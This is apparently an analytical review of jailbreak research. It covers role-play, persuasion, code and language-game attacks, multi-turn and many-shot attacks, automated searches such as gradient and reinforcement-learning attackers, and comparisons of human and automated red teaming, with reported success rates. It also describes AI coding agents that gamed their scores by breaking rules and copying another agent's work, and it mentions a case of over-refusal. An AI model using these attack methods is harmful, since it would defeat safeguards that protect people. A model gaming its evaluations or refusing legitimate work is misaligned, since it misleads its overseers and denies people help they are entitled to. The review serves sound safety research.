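In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as someone else, often a character with no rules. In a fictional jailbreak, the user asks for the harmful material as part of a story. Developers train their models to write fiction and stay in character, and these requests make that training conflict with the training to refuse. Activation measurements by Chua and colleagues fit this explanation, because a persona suppressed the refusal signal in a Llama model while the harm signal remained.

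*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a challenge in which people tried to jailbreak a model on nine tasks. DAN ("do anything now"), the best-known role-play jailbreak, combines an unrestricted character with other techniques. Excluding one unusually easy task, it succeeded in 31.8% of conversations, more than any other combination of techniques. That figure is a rough estimate, since it could come from as few as seven successes in 22 conversations. When participants used a single technique, they most often gave the request a harmless-looking context, which was also the only technique to appear in at least one successful attack on every task.

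Role-play also did well against newer models. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco. Of the five multi-turn strategies they tried, role-play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, compared with 20.04% for the least successful. Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

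### Persuasion and claimed authority

A persuasive request can state its purpose openly in plain language. It adds something that might make a person more willing to help, such as praise or the name of an expert. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The principles come from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers.

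The researchers asked the models how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive request and a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority test, for example, both versions described the same imagined scene, and only the person asking differed. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all.

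| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just answered a milder, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others ask the same | 57% | 76% |
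| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But the effect was uneven. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase, and without it the average rise would be about 12 percentage points instead of 16. Commitment also needs a psychological explanation less than the other principles do, because once a model has answered a similar question, the conversation contains an example for it to follow.

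Compliance with the control requests ranged from 19% to 57%, a difference much larger than the average effect of persuasion. The social-proof control, for instance, already presented the subject as ordinary university material. Small differences in wording and setting can therefore affect compliance more than the principle being tested. Because the researchers wrote only one pair of requests for each principle, the thousands of conversations measure the effect of those wordings very precisely but are much weaker evidence about the principles in general. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

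An attacker who can repeat a request may gain about as much from a second try as from flattery or a famous name. If every control request had a 35.3% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 58% of the time, more often than a single persuasive attempt. The true figure is lower because the chances varied between substances and wordings.

The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained in a pilot test. This was sensible, since persuasion can't change a rate stuck at zero or 100%. But the 16-point increase therefore applies to borderline requests, and the effect on requests that models refuse almost every time could be much smaller.

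A language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, which is fairly good but still allows many disagreements. An answer could count as full compliance if it set out a substantial method with specific quantities, temperatures or yields. This test is stricter than checking for an apology, but it doesn't establish that the chemistry was right.

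#### Does reasoning protect against persuasion?

In an earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, or about 39 points. The increase in 2026 was smaller, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models are more resistant. However, they had also changed the request. By their account, the earlier study asked the model to insult the user, which is much less serious than making a controlled drug, so the two studies can't show how much of the added resistance came from reasoning.

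The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond to social cues from human writing, where people defer to experts and treat relatives more leniently. Training on human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative answers. This is a version of competing objectives, with cooperation outweighing refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured only what the models did and say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

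### Codes, invented languages and rare languages

Other methods keep the request's meaning but change how it is written. A user might put it in a standard computer encoding, a language that is rare in training data, or a language game such as Pig Latin, which alters each word by a fixed rule. *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* (2024; published in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) tests both existing games and newly invented rules. It reports that both are effective at getting past models' safety training, and attributes this to mismatched generalisation.

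A developer can add Pig Latin to the safety data, but not a rule that someone invents after training. A model can refuse a request written with such a rule only if it connects the decoded meaning with what it learned about ordinary requests. The study was published in 2026, but its first version dates from November 2024, so the publication date alone doesn't show that the results apply to 2026 models.

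In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) varied the difficulty of an invented code. Their results help show why codes work on some models and not others. They taught the model a random substitution code during the conversation, sent the harmful request in that code, and decoded the answer. GPT-4o mini flagged harmful answers, and people then removed the false alarms. An answer counted only if it was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific.

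| Target model | Random codes | Any of 11 existing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 59.1% | 28.1% |

These are the shares of 320 HarmBench requests that succeeded at least once. The comparison favours the random codes because they had 20 attempts per request on the Claude models and 36 or 40 on the OpenAI models, while the existing codes had 11. Even so, human checking makes the high rates more convincing than rates based on a model judge alone. All five models are now old.

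#### Why a more capable model can be more vulnerable

An encoded request has to pass two tests. The model must understand it well enough to give a useful answer, and must then fail to refuse:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{does not refuse}\mid\text{understands})$$

Suppose a weak and a strong model can both read an easy code perfectly, but recognise the harm and refuse 95% of the time. The attack succeeds 5% of the time on either model. Now suppose a harder code reduces refusals to 20% of the requests a model understands. If the weak model understands 10% of the requests and the strong one 90%, the attack succeeds 8% of the time on the weak model and 72% on the strong one. The weak model looks safer with the harder code only because it understands fewer requests. If neither model can read the code, the attack never succeeds.

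The numbers in this example are invented, but Huang, Li and Tang found the same pattern in Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The attack worked best with codes of medium difficulty. The models often gave stock refusals when the code was easy, and produced jumbled text or useless answers when it was very hard. Requests in rare languages can also fail because they are too hard for the model. Vicuna, the small model in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, mostly just translated the harmful requests back into English.

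Huang, Li and Tang also argue that this attack becomes stronger as models improve. In tests on 35 requests, the more capable model in a family generally had the higher peak success rate. But on the full set of 320 requests, GPT-4o resisted the attack slightly better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus slightly better than Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers ran their larger searches for effective codes only on the cheaper models, so they may not have found the best ones for GPT-4o. The safest conclusion is that more capable models can use more codes. Whether a model becomes more vulnerable overall also depends on how its safety training improves.

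#### Unfamiliar or overloaded?

Mismatched generalisation explains why a model might not connect a strange code with its refusal training. Huang, Li and Tang prefer another explanation, computational overload. The model has to decode the request, work out an answer, encode it and check whether the request is harmful, all with limited computation. If decoding and encoding take up too much of this, the model does worse at everything else, including recognising harm. As evidence, they show that models' scores on ordinary exam questions fell steadily as the codes became harder.

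That result shows that hard codes impair the models in general, but it doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation. A harder code is also less like ordinary text, so we would expect fewer refusals under either explanation. Researchers could distinguish the two by combining a plainly worded harmful request with a demanding but familiar task. A drop in refusals would support overload, because the request's form would be familiar. The explanations could also both be true, with unfamiliar text producing a weak harm signal and the extra work weakening it further.

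If overload is important, newer models with more room to reason may be less vulnerable to codes that were hard for 2024 models. Zhu and colleagues' tests on newer Claude models can't show whether this is true, because the disguised questions were harmless.

### Harm spread over several turns

A user can also start with harmless questions and gradually move towards the harmful one, or ask for its parts separately. No single message then has to resemble the examples in refusal training, and the whole conversation may be longer or more unusual than those examples. Mismatched generalisation could therefore explain why the model doesn't refuse. Competing objectives may also contribute, because if the model has answered four questions in a series, refusing the fifth would be inconsistent with its earlier answers.

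Conley and Chang sent each of 15 models 2,006 single harmful messages and about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The table shows eight of the models.

| Target model | Success with single messages | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
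| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Attacks over several turns succeeded far more often than single messages against most of these models, but less often against Amazon's Nova models. An attacker with several turns could always stop after the first, so the Nova result should not happen if the two tests used equally difficult material. The single messages and the conversations must therefore differ in ways other than length. The table is good evidence that a low attack success rate on single messages doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation, but it can't show how much the extra turns alone raise the rate.

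The two versions of Grok differed only in whether reasoning was turned on. Turning it on halved the success rate over several turns and reduced it by about 10 points for single messages. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the difference between the two persuasion studies, though it comes from only one model.

#### How far can these rates be trusted?

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need more testing and protection. In an earlier study, its researchers used the company's own AI Validation platform to run automated attacks on open-weight models and reported success rates of up to 92.78% over several turns, according to Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*. Cisco's commercial interest makes the details of selection and judging more important, though it doesn't make the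 results wrong.

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and did not recheck them. They do not report how many labels came from people and how many from software, or how often two judges agreed. They caution that the success rates depend on this labelling and are not a direct measure of harm. Cisco also chose some of the requests because they were known to work well, so the rates don't describe what an ordinary user would encounter.

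The rates are the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of requests that ever succeeded, and the data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Attacks within the same conversation are probably related, which makes the results less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Even if all the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way for GPT-5.4 and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, so small differences in rank mean little. Results for individual subjects are even less certain, because most are based on five attacks per model. The tests used the models without the extra filters and instructions that a finished product may have.

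#### The July test on biological weapons

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing a Wall Street Journal article, that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. According to the headline, attack success rates "hit 88%".

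The 88% figure matches the 88.30% in Cisco's May report, which covers attacks on many subjects, including requests for murder advice and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The model with that rate was Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which is not one of the three chatbots that Constantin names as providing biological information. The 88% therefore shouldn't be taken as a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

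The July test suggests that persistent questioning can get some information from the leading chatbots even on this closely guarded subject. Judging how dangerous that information was requires expertise. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If their questions were legitimate, that was over-refusal. A model can answer harmful questions and refuse legitimate ones on the same subject, because a public health question and a weapons question may use many of the same words.

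### Long contexts filled with examples

Language models can pick up a new task from examples placed before a question, without being retrained. This ability is called in-context learning. An attacker can misuse it by filling the context with examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests. Another such answer then looks like the natural continuation, so following the pattern competes with refusing. A very long run of these examples is also unlike most conversations, so mismatched generalisation may contribute.

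*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed using a few examples in the prompt both to attack models and to protect them. Later versions of the attack exploited models that could read much longer inputs. Tests by Nikolić and colleagues showed that such an attack may reduce the model's accuracy only slightly but still seldom get past its refusals.

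The random codes of 2024 also needed a long context, but their examples taught the model to translate rather than showing it answering harmful requests. This is a harder problem for developers, because each example is harmless on its own and users want models to learn from examples. Huang, Li and Tang note that their attack works only on models that accept long inputs. Longer contexts therefore gave attackers a method that did not work on earlier models.

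The commitment test in the Wharton study is a much smaller case of the same kind. It suggests that a single example may be enough to get past a refusal when the next request is only slightly worse.

### Where these requests come from

Researchers get human-written jailbreaks from people with different motives. Companies hire red teams to attack a model before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They may also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In public challenges, participants attempt a list of tasks. Zhu and colleagues got most of their 28 jailbreaks from people like these. Such collections show what skilled and motivated people can do, but not how often ordinary users attempt jailbreaks.

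*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts built from users' own conversations with a social chatbot, which they had posted on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. The users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, and some were trying to start sexual conversations or to "tame" it. These are real attempts, but people are more likely to post exchanges that are funny, surprising or successful, so the collection is useful for learning what users try but a poor guide to how often it works.

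#### How common are attempts?

Surveys can reach people who never post their jailbreak attempts online. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women who used chatbots said they had tried to jailbreak one. The published percentages imply a sample of about 900 chatbot users, so roughly a quarter said they had tried (about 32% of the men and 16% of the women). Very new and very long-term users were more likely than others to have tried.

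The main reasons survey respondents gave for jailbreaking a chatbot were to explore its limits, to be entertained and to get information it had refused to give. Men mentioned information least often, and women mentioned entertainment least often. Most of these people were probably not trying to commit a crime, though a curious person and someone who intends harm can send the same request. The survey relies on respondents' own idea of a jailbreak, which may include rewording a question after an unnecessary refusal.

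Even if a quarter of users have tried a jailbreak at least once, jailbreaks may be a very small share of all conversations, because someone who experimented for one evening counts the same as someone who tries every day. Users also don't need a jailbreak when the model answers a dangerous question asked directly. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

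#### Are real attempts becoming more sophisticated?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on many measures of complexity and found that the jailbreaks were not significantly more complex. Two collections of conversations from the same population of users sometimes differed more in complexity than jailbreak communities differed from everyone else. This fits the evidence on rewording and persuasion, where a short, ordinary-looking request could be enough to get past a refusal.

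The study concludes that users have reached a ceiling and that the supposed arms race in complexity is not happening. The claim about a ceiling reasonably describes the attempts the study collected, but those attempts are weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, who have good reason to keep their methods private and may be too few to affect an average. Complexity is also a poor measure of danger, since putting a question into the past tense can get it past a refusal and adds almost no complexity.

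The study also found that newer models gave significantly fewer toxic replies while users' attempts stayed stable, and it presents this as a sign that safety mechanisms are improving. That may well be true of the insults, slurs and sexual material that many casual users look for. But toxicity measures offensive language, and clear, polite instructions for making a poison could score very low. Toxic replies could therefore fall without an equal fall in dangerous help.

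## How do automated methods find such requests, and do they find more than people do?

Automated attacks find these requests by trial and error. Software proposes a request, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the score guides the next proposal. People do much the same when they reword a refused request, read the new answer and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks, whether by people or software, as this kind of loop. A computer can repeat the loop thousands of times, so comparisons between people and machines depend heavily on how many attempts each side gets.

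### What the search maximises

Suppose an attacker π writes a request *x* to obtain a prohibited behaviour *r*, and the target model *M* gives an answer *y*. The judge's score, *S<sub>r</sub>*, measures how fully the answer shows that behaviour. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid r),\ y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\left[S_r(x,y)\right]$$

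The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the requests the attacker might write and the answers the target might give.

The formula includes the judge's score but no measure of real harm. If the judge gives high scores to confident nonsense, a search will find requests that produce it. A longer search has more chances to find mistakes by the judge as well as by the target model. Nasr and colleagues found automatic judges vulnerable to this kind of exploitation, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

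Attackers also differ in how much they can see. Some have all of the target model's parameters, while others see only its answers, perhaps with the probability it gave to each word fragment. This difference matters most when an attempt fails, because two refusals may look identical as text even though one request came much closer to getting an answer. An attacker who can see the probabilities can tell which request came closer and build on it.

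### Four kinds of search

| Family | Access to the target | Main cost | What the requests look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | All its parameters | Often hundreds of thousands of trials for one request | A plain request plus a string of odd characters |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Answers only | Tens or hundreds of attempts, plus the attacker model and judge | Ordinary prose |
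| Random variation | Answers only | Many cheap attempts | The original request, sometimes with small random changes |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Answers only for some methods, parameters for others | A training run, after which each new request is cheap | Ordinary prose |

#### Gradient search

A gradient shows how small changes to a model's input would affect its output. Attackers use gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to produce a chosen piece of text, such as the opening of a compliant answer. The search uses this likelihood in place of the judge's score. This often works because the first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, as Qi and colleagues showed.

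The best-known gradient attack makes about 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 word fragments, according to figures that Nasr and colleagues cite. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Still, their own gradient attack succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against a model with a protective instruction in its prompt. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached 98%. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's parameters, so anyone using a gradient attack on GPT-4o has to find the string on another model and hope that it transfers.

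#### Rewriting by an attacker model

An attacker model can read a refusal and revise its request, much as a person would. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much that feedback helps. They gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. The same attacker either made independent attempts or made them in sequence, learning from each result. It succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

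Nasr and colleagues allowed their rewriting search up to 800 queries per task, but most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against models without added defences, successful runs took a median of 13 to 58 queries, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest and GPT-5 mini highest. These tests covered prompt injection, so the numbers may not apply to harmful requests. Rewriting can also change the question, so some of these attacks make the model's answers much less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

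An attacker may not need to write a new jailbreak. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses among 70 published ones. Trying every jailbreak on every request would take many attempts (100,000 for 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 requests), so the software tries only a few on each request and gradually favours the ones that work on that model. Its success rate averaged up to 97% across 15 open-weight models, as judged by another model that had agreed with about 95% of the labels in a validation set.

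The best jailbreak varied from model to model. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, using a learned method to choose the jailbreak raised success by around 40% compared with the jailbreaks that were strongest on average. This makes old jailbreaks more useful to people with little expertise, who no longer have to know which one suits a particular model. However, some of the 15 models tested were very small, and the only test on a closed model was a small case study of Grok.

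#### Random variation

The simplest automated attack sends a request repeatedly, sometimes with small random changes. It doesn't use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, but it can still get a surprising number of requests past a model's refusals.

Chouldechova and colleagues studied why more randomness in a model's answers helps this attack. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, collecting 49 answers per request in each setting. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as answers became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts, though the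 judge's false alarms also accumulate over those attempts.

### Why constant refusal teaches an attacker so little

Reinforcement learning can train an attacker model to write better requests. It makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. In a batch of *n* attempts, the adjustment for attempt *i* depends on

$$s_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

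where *s* is the judge's score. If the target refuses every request, all the scores are zero and so are all the differences. The attacker then has no indication of which request came closest.

Rare successes barely help. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each batch contains 100 attempts, about 99% of batches will have no successes. A model that almost always refuses is therefore hard to train against, even if a reliable jailbreak exists.

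A similar pattern appears outside jailbreaking. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small puzzle-solving models on 9 million games and controlled how often the games included a useful change of strategy. When the change was rare, reinforcement learning failed to discover it and made it rarer still. Near the boundary between failure and success, a run learned the change for every rule of the puzzle or for none. With four to eight times as much training, models learned one change that they had never learned within the original budget. Failure to train an attacker may therefore show only that the training budget was too small.

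Burzyński and colleagues compared two ways around the problem with training directly against the original target. Their own method, Curriculum of Models, starts with easier versions of the target and moves to harder ones as the attacker improves. The other, the propensity bound, replaces the judge's simple score with an estimate that gives some credit before the original target has produced a success. Both methods require modifying the target, so an outsider can use them only on open-weight models.

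The researchers first trained a separate attacker for each of several prohibited behaviours, choosing behaviours that an untrained attacker had failed to obtain in thousands of attempts. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target, but its rates ranged from below 1% to 61%, and some curriculum runs also never succeeded. Direct training and the propensity bound each reached 1% in only one combination.

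The attackers' own safety training caused some of these failures. Many attackers trained with the propensity bound were still refusing to write attacks at the end of training. A follow-up test reduced this tendency to refuse, but only one of three runs found a working jailbreak, so the refusals weren't the only cause.

### Attacks on behaviours absent from the attacker's training

An attacker trained on one behaviour might memorise a request that works, so Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on eight prohibited behaviours and tested them on 39 others. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on those 39, averaged over three training runs per method.

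| Target model | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum of Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

These are high rates for one attempt, especially since an answer had to meet every requirement of a strict scoring guide. The attackers had learned something about getting past the target's refusals that also worked for behaviours outside their training. A developer can't assume that a prohibited subject is safe just because nobody has trained an attacker on it.

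With several behaviours, the method that did best on single behaviours came second to the propensity bound, and direct training beat it slightly on gpt-oss-120b. An attacker can succeed first on the easy behaviours and apply what it learns to the hard ones, which the researchers think may explain why direct training did so well on gpt-oss-120b. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success, so the third must have averaged about 21%. This resembles the all-or-nothing learning in the puzzle experiments.

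The new behaviours were fairly similar to the old ones. All 47 came from the same list of requests about dangerous or illegal materials, so the results don't show that the attackers would succeed with requests about fraud or harassment. Each attacker also faced the same target in training and testing. gpt-oss-120b judged all the answers, including its own, which leaves some doubt about whether the most technical ones were correct.

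OpenAI has trained an attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. Wallace and colleagues built it mainly to find prompt injections. It trained against a varied group of defending models that were also learning. The defenders improved as the attacker did, which should help to avoid long stretches in which every attack fails. GPT-Red could query the defender before submitting its final attack, and often received the probabilities behind the defender's answers as well as the answers. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

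### AI agents that improve the methods

Researchers have also begun to automate the design of attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents more than 30 published gradient attacks, the results of each, and a program for testing new versions. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next version. They were trying to improve the methods used to search for jailbreaks, and didn't write any jailbreaks themselves.

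The best methods designed by the agents succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety classifier, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. In a separate test, the agents developed methods on three unrelated models, using random text as the goal. The researchers then tried these methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. Each case only required making the model print a particular harmless word, which is much easier to define and score than a useful answer to a dangerous request.

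The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one published method. The researchers saw no fundamentally new kind of attack, though they suspect their setup limited the agents. They treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The methods need the target's parameters, which limits their direct use against closed models like GPT-4o.

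The agents sometimes improved the score without improving the attack. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it broke the rules on the length of the added text and tried many random starting points to find one that happened to score well. Its scores rose in development but not on new test cases. Another agent looked at the solutions of an agent on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Research by AI agents therefore needs hidden test cases and some supervision.

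### People and machines on the same tasks

Several studies have compared people with automated attacks directly. Their results point in different directions, largely because their budgets differ so much.

| Study and task | People: budget | People: success | Automated: budget | Automated: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 240 harmful requests on each of three models | Up to three people per request, 30 minutes each, several turns | 51.7% to 87.9% | Six attacks combined, default settings, one turn | 8.3% to 68.3% |
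| Nasr and colleagues, 29 prompt injection tasks | Usually up to 500 people per task | 100% as a group | One run per task, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, same tasks | The best participant to try all 29 | 75% | Same run | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues, 30 security puzzles | Average of 8 attempts per session | 47.6% | Average of 472 attempts per session | 69.5% |

#### Professional attackers against 2024 software

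In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), mostly at the data company Scale AI, reported the widest gap in favour of people. They tested three versions of a small Llama 3 model that other researchers had strengthened against attack. On each version, experienced red teamers had a success rate at least 19 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. GPT-4o helped to judge the answers but was not a target.

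The study compares conversations with single messages at least as much as it compares people with software. The automated attacks had only one turn, while about 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one. Software can also hold a conversation, so later automated attacks need not be limited to one turn. The software may also have done worse because it used default settings, as *Claudini* found that even simple tuning could substantially improve older methods. On the other hand, two of the six automated attacks used the models' parameters, which the people could not see. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

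Judging doesn't explain the gap between the human and automated success rates. An attempt by a person counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the attempts the reviewers had approved, so the reported human rates are probably a little low.

Automated attacks have improved since then. One of the three Llama versions used circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity. In 2024, people got past it on 51.7% of requests, and the six automated attacks together on 8.3%. The following year, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on HarmBench against the same type of defence, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They placed no tight limit on computing power and designed their attacks for the defences they were testing, so the two experiments weren't equivalent. Still, their result shows that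 the 8.3% reflected the weakness of the six earlier attacks more than the strength of the defence.

#### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues held a public competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 tasks that the competition shared with their automated search. This result is useful to a developer, who wants to know whether anyone can break a system, but it is weak evidence that people are better at it than automated search. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

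The software ran once per task, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its results considerably. Comparing it with individuals is fairer, but only three participants tried all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on about two more tasks than the software, and the other two succeeded on fewer than it did. Participants also put more effort into some tasks than others, and the scoring rewarded short attacks, so they weren't simply trying to succeed as often as possible.

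#### Scripts against typing

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) at Dreadnode, an AI security company, analysed 214,271 attempts at puzzles by 1,674 users of the company's practice site over 400 days. When users used automation for at least part of a puzzle, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they typed every attempt. Most of the puzzles involved getting a model to reveal a secret, which is a different task from getting it to give harmful help.

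The automated sessions averaged about 59 times as many attempts, so their 22-point advantage is not very impressive. People also chose when to automate. Those who could write a script may already have been more skilled, and few would bother to automate a puzzle they could solve by hand in five minutes. This preference for automating harder puzzles probably explains part of why the median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one took 11.6. The researchers acknowledge that such selection makes the comparison harder to interpret.

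In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user also typed some of the attempts. Even the fully automated cases began with a person writing code to test an idea. The study is therefore better evidence for giving people good tools than for replacing them. In one case, a script found the secret on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up.

#### The 2026 comparison

GPT-Red provides the strongest recent evidence for automation. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about one for every 31 attempts. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model not specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single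 attack. It did better when it could test its ideas on the target first, but GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the human participants.

OpenAI was testing its own system, and GPT-Red had a huge training budget that no competitor could match. The participants also varied in skill, so their average is a poor measure of the best human attackers. But special training probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.5. By mid-2026, a general-purpose model could apparently do about as well at prompt injection as a typical group of competition entrants.

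People may still have an advantage in thinking of new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the successes of their automated search, and the agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined published work. But Wallace and colleagues credit GPT-Red with novel strategies, including one that imitates the target's reasoning. Of these comparisons, only the one by Li and colleagues focuses on refusals of harmful requests, and its automated attacks date from 2024 or earlier.

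## Do requests that defeat one model also defeat others?

Outsiders can't see GPT-4o's parameters, so some attackers develop requests on an open-weight model and hope they transfer to GPT-4o. Transfer also matters to developers, because a jailbreak posted for one company's chatbot may work on another's.

People who say that jailbreaks transfer may mean that the same text works unchanged on a second model. They may mean only that the same technique works after someone adapts it, with new wording or more attempts. Or they may mean that the models fail because of a weakness they share. A technique can work on two models for different reasons, and two models can share a weakness even if no single text defeats both.

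### The same text on another model

When text that defeats one model is sent unchanged to another, the results range from almost total failure to complete success. The strings of odd characters that failed on GPT-4o in tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion were developed against Vicuna, a small open-weight model. They worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which may be why its weaknesses resembled those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4o to resist this known attack.

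Attacks written in ordinary language have often transferred better between models. *ICON* (2026) describes an attack that builds a context around a harmful request over several turns. The researchers took prompts that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to others. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with an old jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for use on the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Another team wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to several companies' models, according to Futurism's *No Rhyme or Reason*.

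| Text | Source | Target model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of odd characters | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% |
| Strings of odd characters | Vicuna | GPT-4o | 1% |
| *ICON* prompts | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| *ICON* prompts | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92.3% |
| *ICON* prompts | GPT-4o | Qwen-max | 67.9% |
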